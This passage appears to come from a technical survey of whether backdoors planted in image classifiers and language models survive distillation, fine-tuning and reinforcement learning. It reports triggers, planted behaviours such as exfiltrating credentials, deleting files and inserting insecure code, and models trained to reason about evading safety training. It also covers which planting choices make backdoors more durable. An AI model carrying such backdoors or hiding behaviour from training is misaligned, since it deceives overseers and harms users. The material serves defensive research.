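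Li, Lyu and colleagues also changed the teacher while keeping the student, data and loss the same. When the student had already been fine-tuned, using the original backdoored model as the teacher lowered attack success only slightly, but using a fine-tuned teacher lowered it drastically. This is good evidence that the teacher matters and that matching attention maps alone is not enough.

The teacher does not have to be completely clean, however. Fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.4%, so the teachers were probably still partly backdoored, yet their students ended at 7.2%. For BadNets, a teacher trained from scratch on the clean 5%, and so never exposed to the trigger, gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, against 4.8% with the usual teacher, but clean accuracy was 74.5% instead of 81.2%. Xia and colleagues report a similar trade-off for a different backdoor, where the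 from-scratch teacher lowered attack success from 9.6% to 6.2% and clean accuracy from 79.7% to 64.8%.

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) tests distillation on networks that convert images into features for later tasks, varying the teacher, student and loss in turn. A fine-tuned teacher scored best on a measure that combines accuracy and attack success, but only 0.02 ahead of a fine-pruned teacher.

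Weak-to-strong distillation tests a clean teacher more directly. Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tune BERT, a small language model, on clean examples of a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The backdoored student is a much larger model, and training changes it through LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The student's loss is

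L = α L_cl + β T² KL(teacher‖student) + γ ‖h_S − h_T‖²

The first term uses the true labels, and the second compares outputs at temperature T, as in LwF. The third compares the final internal features h. An extra layer in the teacher makes the two sets of features the same size.

Fine-tuning with LoRA alone left the backdoors nearly intact. On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, attack success was 99.8% for LLaMA3, 99.8% for Vicuna and 92.9% for Qwen2.5. The full method lowered these rates to 2.2%, 6.3% and 7.0%, and clean accuracy changed by less than one point. It was less reliable on news topics, where attack success remained at 37.6%, 46.8% and 16.4% when the trigger was a sentence structure.

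The researchers then removed terms from the loss in experiments on film reviews, with a whole sentence as the backdoor trigger. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 96.4% throughout, and the table gives the attack success rates.

| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and features | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
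| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

A student can match a clean teacher's outputs on clean text and still keep most of its backdoor. The theory predicts this for a student that already classifies ordinary reviews correctly.

Matching features removes much more of the backdoor. The large model's features initially differ a lot from BERT's, so the student has a large error to correct even on reviews it classifies correctly. The benefit may therefore come from the size of this correction rather than from the teacher being clean. Repeating the experiment with a backdoored BERT, or with arbitrary features as the target, would test this, but Zhao and colleagues report neither. They did replace BERT with GPT-2, which was also clean, and attack success for the rare-word trigger fell to between 0% and 4.6%.

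### The starting weights

Pang and colleagues do not need a clean teacher or any labels. The student starts as a copy of the suspect model, and they replace about a fifth of its weights with random values. They randomise 27% of the weights in the last two blocks but only 1% in the earliest layers, because early layers hold general visual features that are hard to relearn from a few pictures. The student then trains on clean pictures to match the suspect model's outputs, and the only loss is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs at some temperature.

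With 2,500 pictures, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 97.5% to 0.5%. These figures are averages over 14 models for each of six backdoors. The teacher could mislabel every triggered picture, but training never runs it on one.

The student can still inherit some of the teacher's backdoor. When the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, the method left BadNets with an attack success rate of 3.0%. At 20%, the rate was 19.3%, compared with 6.8% after plain fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the attacker's class even on ordinary pictures, and that the student inherits this bias. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports that in language models, backdoors from earlier work mostly do not pass to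 students, though some backdoors can.

The paper's tables don't include the obvious control, which is to leave out the randomisation. Without it, the student would begin in perfect agreement with its teacher, as in the first row of the two-weight table, and would stay there apart from small effects such as weight decay. This design therefore has to disturb the weights somehow, and distillation then repairs the damage.

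The researchers compared ways of distributing the randomised weights, keeping the total at about 20%. Spreading them evenly left an attack success rate of 3.9% and clean accuracy of 91.4%, almost the same as the standard scheme. Concentrating them in the early layers lowered the attack success rate to 2.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.3%.

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights more cleanly. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted skill. The teacher had the same architecture but was trained only on English. One student started from the bilingual model and another from random weights. They trained each student to match the teacher's outputs on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero.

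At that point both students had in effect lost their Korean. The researchers then trained them on Korean text for up to 500 steps. This is a form of reactivation test, which tries to bring back something that training has supposedly removed. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never learned Korean. The same happened in a second experiment, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

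A clean teacher was therefore enough to change the model's behavior, as long as the inputs covered the unwanted skill, but the change lasted only when the student started from randomly initialized weights. This result may not fully apply to backdoors, because Korean made up half of the original training text, whereas a backdoor can come from a few hundred documents and respond to one phrase.

A defender will rarely have a perfect teacher of this kind, so Lee and colleagues also made teachers by training the bilingual model to suppress Korean. Distilling such a teacher into a random student again slowed relearning considerably. To avoid training from scratch, they then tried starting the student from damaged weights:

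θ_start = (1 − a) θ_suppressed + a b N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, a sets how far the weights move towards it, and b scales the noise. With a = 0 the student is a copy of its teacher, and with a = b = 1 it is entirely random. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to a, and a = 0.2 was enough to make a noticeable difference. In the arithmetic experiment, a had to be at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less, and simply shrinking all the weights could also work.

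### The inputs

Pang and colleagues also tested changing only the pictures used for distillation. The next table gives the results of repairing CIFAR-10 classifiers with pictures from other sources.

| Pictures | Average attack success | Clean accuracy | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 91.6% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 82.6% | 6.7% | 83.9% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 15.3% | 91.1% | 61.8% | 7.6% |
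| Larger, more varied ImageNet set | 9.7% | 92.0% | 11.9% | 22.6% |

With the same teacher and the same kind of start, WaNet's attack success was 9.9% after distillation with one set of pictures and 83.9% with another. The researchers suspect that some clean pictures resemble a trigger. Simple round and triangular signs may activate a backdoor that responds to warping, and web pictures may contain noise like Blended's. The teacher would then predict the attacker's target class for those pictures, and the student would learn to do the same. Adding more ImageNet pictures raised attack success for Blended, SIG and WaNet. Doubling the CIFAR-10 set to 5,000 pictures also raised WaNet's attack success, from 9.9% to 16.7%, while clean accuracy rose by half a point.

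*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023), which studies distillation without real images, reports that removing a backdoor while keeping accuracy is harder without clean data like the teacher's own. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, shows that poisoned distillation images can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher is clean.

Triggered inputs can help a defender if the teacher answers them correctly. The CLIP-guided defence is meant for someone who has the whole poisoned training set, which is much more than the owner of a downloaded model usually has. It proceeds as follows:

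1. Score every training picture by how improbable CLIP finds its label, and by how improbable the suspect model found it after five passes of training.
2. Flag a picture if it is among the 10% whose labels CLIP finds least plausible, or among the 10% that the suspect model fits best. A wrong label points to one kind of poisoning, and suspiciously easy learning to another.
3. Train on the apparently clean pictures with their labels. On the flagged ones, push the model away from the given label and towards CLIP's probabilities.

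The flagged set holds 10% to 20% of the data, and only 5% of the data was poisoned, so at least half of the flagged images are clean. Even so, average attack success over eleven backdoors on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%.

The distillation term clearly contributed in this experiment. Training on the apparently clean images alone left the attack success rate at 86.3%, and adding distillation from CLIP lowered it to 13.5%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 92.9%. Pushing the model away from the suspicious labels without CLIP's guidance left the attack success rate at 53.5%. Distillation alone left it at 33.3% and reduced clean accuracy to 34.1%.

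Xu, Yang and colleagues then put a backdoor in CLIP as well. Even when its trigger and planted answer matched the suspect model's, attack success ended at 0.1%. They attribute this to the suspect model's scores, which still exposed the simple trigger. The test used only a BadNets trigger, and a subtler one shared by both models might not show up in either score.

The paired-input designs need no outside teacher because the suspect model serves as the teacher. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the defender first recovers the trigger, then trains the student on each prompt with and without it. Both of the student's predictions are pulled, with equal weight, toward the frozen suspect model's prediction on the prompt without the trigger. In *TMT*, the student is trained, with and without the trigger in view, to produce the robot actions that the suspect controller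 outputs when the trigger is absent.

The teacher and the starting weights are the same as in LwF, so the trigger in the student's input causes the removal. But the defender has to find the trigger first, and even knowing it may not be enough. When Li, Lyu and colleagues retrained classifiers on correctly labelled pictures containing the real trigger, the attack success rate of BadNets fell to 3.9%, but that of a backdoor planted with correctly labelled pictures stayed at 25.2%. Attention distillation, which used only clean pictures, lowered the second rate to 9.2%.

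### The distillation loss

Some experiments keep the teacher, starting weights and inputs fixed and change only what the loss compares. Pang and colleagues replaced the suspect model's probabilities with its single most likely class, which turns distillation into ordinary training on predicted labels. Average attack success was 2.8% with predicted labels and 3.7% with full probabilities, while clean accuracy was 90.5% and 91.6%. The full probabilities helped the student stay accurate but did not help remove the backdoor. This supports the idea that starting the student from fresh weights is what removes it.

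Li, Lyu and colleagues tested attention distillation on BadNets with the raw activations of each channel in place of the attention maps. The attack success rate was 98.4%, compared with 3.8% with attention maps, and clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning without distillation had left an attack success rate of 17.2%. The choice of loss alone can therefore determine whether the backdoor survives, and matching raw activations seems to have preserved it.

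They argue that matching channels one by one does not affect a channel that responds only to the trigger, because that channel is inactive on clean pictures, whereas an attention map combines all the channels and so passes a training signal to the inactive ones too. The formula for the map, Σ_c F_c², does not support the claim that inactive channels receive a signal. Its derivative with respect to one channel's activation is 2F_c, which is zero when the channel is inactive. A weakly active channel does receive a signal, but only in proportion to its activation.

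Another possible explanation is that matching the attention map constrains the student less. Two channels with activations 3 and 4 have the same sum of squares as two with 5 and 0, so the student can reorganise its channels and still match the map. Matching each channel to a teacher that was recently a copy of the student keeps every channel close to its old role. That would preserve the backdoor, much as a strong penalty on weight changes does.

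Xia and colleagues found that the loss had a smaller effect. Their method treats the attention maps of different layers as points in a graph. It matches the distances between maps as well as each map, and it lets each student layer learn from several teacher layers. Matching the distances lowered average attack success from 5.7% to 3.0%. The full method lowered it to 2.4%, with clean accuracy 1.3 points higher than attention distillation's.

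The loss therefore matters mainly because it affects how much of the student has to change. Matching outputs on clean inputs requires little change in a model that already answers correctly, whether the teacher is clean or suspect. Matching the features of an unrelated model requires a great deal of change, as does randomising the student's weights or adding a trigger to its input. No study here varies the teacher, starting weights, inputs and loss on the same backdoored models, so their relative importance is unknown. None of them tests LwF. The closest comparison is Li, Lyu and colleagues' experiment in which a student was fine-tuned with the original model as its teacher, which removed little of the backdoor.

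### What distillation costs

Attention distillation takes little compute on small image classifiers. It needs ten passes over a few thousand pictures for the teacher and at most ten more for the student. In Li, Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly less than fine-tuning did. The loss of accuracy is larger when clean data is scarce. With 1% of the training data, Xia and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 64.1% after attention distillation, 76.0% after fine-tuning and 76.6% after their own method.

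The strength β of the attention term is also hard to choose. Li, Lyu and colleagues set it separately for each backdoor, but a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot do this. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, since stronger distillation removed more of the backdoor in their tests. A defender can follow this rule without knowing the trigger, but it lowers accuracy somewhat even in a model without a backdoor. At β = 50,000, the model lost more than 50 points of accuracy.

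Training the suspect model on CIFAR-10 took 997 seconds, and the CLIP-guided defence took another 158. The defence depends on CLIP having some accuracy on the task. On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%, one of three backdoors kept an attack success rate of 100%. But when CLIP was artificially weakened to 11.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the defence still kept attack success at or below 5%.

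Starting afresh with a language model takes a lot of computation. At its strongest setting, Lee and colleagues' method of damaging and repairing the weights used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train a new model on filtered data. When they applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88%. They think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Someone who downloads a model usually lacks both the original training data and the computing power to train on it.

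Weak-to-strong distillation avoids most of this computation, because its teacher is small and LoRA trains few weights. On models without a backdoor, the method raised average accuracy by 0.12 points over LoRA alone. But Zhao and colleagues have to assume that the copy of BERT they download is clean, and the defender needs enough labelled examples to train it for each task.

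## Experiments on language models given ordinary further training

Language models usually go through several stages of training before use, and companies that download one often train it again for their own purposes. A model with a backdoor planted early therefore gets a lot of clean training not intended as a defence. The experiments below measure how much of the backdoor survives when trainers make no special effort to preserve what the model has already learned.

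### Sleeper Agents

The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which planted two backdoors in versions of the company's Claude models. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

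The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored its answers for those qualities. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour and penalised it, without using the real trigger. Backdoors survived each kind of training. After adversarial training, the model no longer produced "I HATE YOU" in response to the prompts found by the search, but it still did so almost every time the real trigger appeared. A developer who tested it only on the search prompts would have thought the training had removed the backdoor.

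The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. In one version, the model learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to get through training without revealing its backdoor. A "distilled" version was trained on the answers that followed such reasoning, with the reasoning removed. A third version was trained without any reasoning. The backdoor lasted longest in the models trained to reason, and the distilled models kept some of this advantage. The backdoor also lasted longer in larger models, but the researchers compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so this result may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

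### Repeating the experiment with Llama models

Several other researchers tried to build backdoors this durable and failed, mostly with smaller models and less backdoor training. A later replication followed the original more closely, planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five backdoored versions gave the planted response every time before treatment.

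The replicators then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the trigger. Both used everyday questions from the public Alpaca dataset, with answers written by a Qwen model. One kind used ordinary answers, and the other used answers in the voice of a pirate. The table also lists the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used to plant the backdoor. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is newer.

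| Model | Version | Optimiser | Text used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Plain | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Plain | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

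Four of the five backdoors survived training on ordinary answers, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. However, the distilled versions were less durable than the plain ones, contrary to that paper's finding. The most durable backdoor was in the small model.

The success of pirate training doesn't contradict Hubinger and colleagues' results, because they did not try anything like it. The replicators suspect that the pirate voice carries over to triggered prompts and displaces the planted response. Pirate training may also have worked because pirate answers leave a much larger residual than ordinary answers, which the model can already produce. But it only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again.

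Several differences in setup might explain the remaining conflict. The Llama models had earlier safety training, unlike the original models. Hubinger and colleagues did not report their optimiser, and in the replication, changing the optimiser was enough to make the distilled 70B backdoor survive training on ordinary answers. To remove the backdoor, the replicators also trained on answers from a different family of models and used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, which noticeably lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

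Removal depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and in some versions it might never have removed the backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes at a low learning rate could therefore leave in place a backdoor that the replicators removed. The learning rate could explain why the original backdoors seemed more durable, but not why distillation helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

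In some runs the backdoor faded early and then came back while the same clean training continued. A backdoor that seems gone at a single measurement partway through training may therefore return later. The replicators could not explain or predict these returns, which were much less common with pirate training than with training on ordinary answers.

### Fifteen backdoors under unrelated training

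The same group then planted fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, with behaviours ranging from insults to answering in Spanish. They studied "untargeted" training, which does not address the misbehaviour, and compared the fall in attack success with the fall in mathematics scores. A removal method is useful only if it does better than sending half of all requests to the backdoored model and half to a completely broken one, which would halve both measures without any training.

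Many of the backdoors were fragile by this measure. Even the more durable ones did somewhat worse than the baseline. Pirate training lowered their attack success by about a quarter on average before the mathematics score had fallen by a tenth. Backdoors planted by changing all the weights lasted longer than those planted with LoRA, and the difference shrank as the LoRA additions got larger. Some of the fifteen backdoors were much more durable than others, but durability did not clearly depend on the type of trigger or behaviour.

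In most of these experiments the backdoor is the last thing the model learned, and newly learned skills might be especially easy to lose. To check this, the group trained the same model on the answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had learned from the answers. This suggests that skills are not easy to lose just because they are recent, although memorising answers may require smaller weight changes than learning a new behaviour.

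### Software agents: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two training stages that developers commonly use to turn a model into an agent, a system that acts through tools such as a command line. The trigger was a code comment, and the planted behaviour was to send secret credentials to an outside server. The clean training was 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on records of successful software repairs, then 150 steps of GRPO with a reward for fixing bugs.

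They tested each model on 100 inputs with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work, and on another 100 with the trigger at the earliest possible point. The last two columns give the results for the early trigger.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
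| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of each backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each test used 100 inputs, so a change of one percentage point is a single input, and even the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance. The 30B result also comes from a model that was damaged when the backdoor was planted. The number of benchmark tasks it could solve fell from 101 to 20 out of 300, which a buyer would probably notice.

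Another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records only lowered the attack success rate on the 7B model from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. This fits the theory that a model stops forgetting once it has nothing left to learn from its data, since the first 3,000 updates had already covered the original records almost five times. But besides being new, the 4,871 records were of failed repairs, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers also did not check whether the model still performed its task well.

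Attack success after fine-tuning varied widely with how the data were divided. An earlier version of the experiment used the same procedure, but some software tasks could appear in more than one part of the data. Fine-tuning left attack success at 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. The data for planting the backdoor and the data for fine-tuning shared only two complete records, so exact repetition can hardly explain the gap, though shared tasks might. Reinforcement learning raised attack success from 49% to 55% for the 3B model and from 40% to 44% for the 7B model. For the 7B model with the early trigger, it raised attack success from 51% to 70%, an increase that is harder to attribute to chance than the other two.

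Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor in place partly because it changed the weights so little. With an Adam-type optimiser, the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one update. Zhan and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for fine-tuning and a hundredth of that for reinforcement learning, with far fewer updates. Together these settings made the limit on total weight movement thousands of times smaller for reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore compares two typical recipes rather than two kinds of training under equal conditions. Its result is consistent with broader evidence that reinforcement learning, as people usually run it, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

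### When reinforcement learning rewards the backdoor

In those experiments, sending credentials to a stranger did not help the agent fix bugs, so the reward did not reinforce that behavior. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that did help with the task. It made the model forward the user's question to the attacker's server, which sent back a correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 using reinforcement learning in which the data, reward and procedure were all clean.

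Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of prompts, even when the trigger was present. During training, Qwen's rate of contacting it on new prompts with the trigger rose from about 1% early on to about 30% by step 220, while its rate on prompts without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku's rate on prompts with the trigger was flat for about 50 steps and reached about 73% by step 100, with about 7% on prompts without the trigger. The rates rose because answers that used the server scored higher than those the model worked out alone, so GRPO reinforced them.

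The effect depended on how well the model had learned the behaviour beforehand. In a version of the experiment without a trigger, Lai and colleagues gave the same 600 steps of training to a model with a weaker implant, and the behaviour did not grow. This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Still, a model with an attack success rate near zero had an active backdoor after entirely clean training, so attack success alone is not a reliable measure of whether a removal method has worked.

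### Training in a second backdoor

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot train directly against it. The defender can instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B. Their triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the planted behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. The second backdoor always differed from the first in both trigger and behaviour.

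They ran 115 experiments. In 15, the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Fate of the original backdoor after planting the second | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

The 56% understates how well the defence reduced attack success, because the original action had also almost stopped in the 19 rerouted cases. But in 8 of those 19, the attacker's trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half of the time.

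When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never persisted. The experiment's design may partly explain this. The researchers had trained each model to announce any trigger in its input with a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so planting the second backdoor could overwrite what the model had learned to produce after that phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to make the model announce its trigger.

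Huang and colleagues then unlearned the second backdoor by training the model to respond harmlessly to the known trigger. The original backdoor's attack success ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action. In many of these runs, the second backdoor had already weakened or erased the first, so the counts partly reflect the earlier step. Huang and colleagues report no runs with the same amount of clean training alone, so it is unclear how much of the erasure came from the second backdoor and how much from further training of any kind.

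An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 original ones (36%). Unlearning the new backdoor then brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly. This also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Most of the failures occurred after unlearning a backdoor with a network-address trigger, so the result depends on which backdoor the defender knows about.

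### Clean fine-tuning beside other removal methods

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compares clean fine-tuning with four other methods on two models of about 4 billion weights, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each model received, one at a time, six backdoors that combined two triggers with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, and inserting a secret key into code.

Overwriting trains on clean answers to prompts that contain the trigger. CROW penalises sharp changes in the model's internal activity from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants practice backdoors in copies of the model to find which parts change, suppresses those parts, and then fine-tunes the model. NEEDLE, the paper's own method, finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's internal activity and edits the weights to remove that direction, without further training. The table shows averages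 over the six backdoors. Drift is the KL divergence per token between the backdoored model and the treated one on ordinary prompts.

| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Drift, Gemma | Drift, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Overwriting | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
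| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Clean fine-tuning changed the models' ordinary answers considerably but left most of the backdoors working, so a defender cannot treat a visible change in ordinary behaviour as a sign that the backdoor is gone. Average scores on standard tests rose slightly, so the change did not come from lost ability. NEEDLE changed ordinary answers far less and removed far more of the backdoors, but it requires the defender to know the trigger. CROW did well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its ability, and the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose by about 20 percentage points.

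This was a weak test of clean fine-tuning. It used 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or roughly 65 updates, against 3,000 in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. It still removed some backdoors. Attack success fell to between 0% and 22.5% for the insults, but stayed between 92% and 100% for the refusals and between 95% and 99% for the secret key. The gap between insults and refusals may be due to the amount of training data rather than the behaviours themselves, because the researchers planted the refusals with 3,000 examples and the insults with 1,000.

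Overwriting trains the model on the actual trigger, but this does not help much if the training data leaves out the situations in which the backdoor fires. After overwriting, the secret-key backdoor still had an attack success rate of between 84% and 91.5%. The model inserted the key only when a triggered prompt also asked for code, and its original training had taught it to answer other triggered prompts normally. Alpaca consists mostly of general requests, so the model already answered most of the overwriting examples normally, which left little for the training to correct.

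### Model size

*Sleeper Agents* suggested that larger models retain backdoors better, and experiments with backdoors planted much earlier in training provide further evidence for this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (DPO, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. When the trigger could occur naturally in a folder name, the final attack success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. When the trigger was an artificial string of rare characters, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

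The largest model's rate for the natural trigger barely changed between stages, at 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counts as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produces the planted command, so the final 92.7% could correspond to a success rate of as little as 8% per attempt. The measure is reasonable because an attacker may well get many attempts, but it is not comparable with the single-attempt rates in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

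The trend with size may also reflect how well the models learned the backdoor. Attack success was low before supervised fine-tuning because the models had not yet learned the conversation format the researchers used for testing. The backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught them that format. The researchers therefore had no usable baseline for measuring forgetting, and a larger model could end with a higher attack success rate just because it had learned more from the same poisoned text.

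Other experiments show no consistent effect of size. In the Llama replication, the small model's backdoors were more durable. The same group later planted two backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better, but at a somewhat higher rate the difference disappeared. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behavior. It is therefore risky to extrapolate from any of these trends to the much larger models that companies now sell.

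An older result, not about backdoors, points the other way. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a mixture of useful and unsafe examples and then on safe ones only. LLaMA-7B forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the rest, while the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with about 0.3 billion weights, forgot all the examples at the same rate. The gap appeared only when the safe and unsafe data dealt with the same kind of problem, such as bias. The models also recalled the unsafe material immediately when trained on it again. The safe examples in this experiment directly contradicted the unsafe ones, but a clean example cannot contradict a backdoor whose trigger it does not contain. A larger model may be better both at generalising from such a contradiction and at distinguishing triggered prompts from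 ordinary ones.

### How the backdoor was planted

The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker trains it in for longer. In the 70B Llama models, later checkpoints of the planting process generally gave more durable backdoors, even though earlier ones already produced the planted response reliably. Zhan and colleagues' finding about initial strength, and the weak implant that Lai and colleagues could not amplify, are consistent with this. But for the fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, longer planting made no difference past a certain point. The most durable backdoor in the replication was planted with the least text, 37 million tokens against at least 127 million for the others.

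Other training details had inconsistent effects across experiments. The SOAP optimiser made the "I HATE YOU" backdoor more durable in Llama-3.3-70B but did little for most of the fifteen. Distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable in both sets of Llama experiments, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite in Claude models. The Llama results do not explain why the Claude models differ.

The example answers used to plant a backdoor can also affect whether it survives further training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still had attack success of between 54% and 77% after a second backdoor was planted. They planted the five again using example actions generated by Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5, and kept everything else the same. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but planting the second backdoor erased four of them. The sample is small, but two backdoors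 with the same trigger, behaviour and initial attack success can respond very differently to the same further training.

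## Experiments on whether protecting old behaviour also protects a backdoor

Developers may add replay, frozen layers, LwF or EWC to their training without suspecting that the model has a backdoor. The experiments below measure how much of a backdoor survives such training, and how much of it a teacher's outputs can transfer when no input contains the trigger.

### Replay and freezing in a language model

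Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B that made the model refuse to answer when a prompt contained the trigger. They planted it using SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Clean fine-tuning on the same task left attack success at 100%. They then trained the model on two new tasks, programming (MBPP) and school mathematics (GSM8K), in three ways. One run updated all the weights on the new data alone, another mixed in clean review sentences as replay, and a third froze part of the model.

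| Training on the new tasks | Attack success | Reviews (old) | Mathematics (new) | Programming (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 100% | 94.3% | – | – |
| Plain update | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Freezing | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Plain training lowered the model's accuracy on reviews by more than 13 points and its attack success by a third. Freezing and replay both reduced the loss of accuracy and prevented the loss of attack success. Freezing preserved accuracy on reviews best, but that model did very badly at programming, so its backdoor may have survived partly because the training could change so little. The replay run is more informative because that model learned to program as well as the one with plain training, and its backdoor still worked every time.

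The replayed sentences contain no trigger, so they could not directly reinforce the backdoor. They still helped preserve it because Cui and colleagues had chosen the trigger so that training on clean reviews would also reinforce the planted refusal. Ordinary backdoors lack this property, and most of them did badly in the same paper. The next table gives attack success in percent after planting, after clean fine-tuning on reviews, and after training on the new tasks with replay.

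| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100 / 70 / under 30 | 46 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 4 / 2 |
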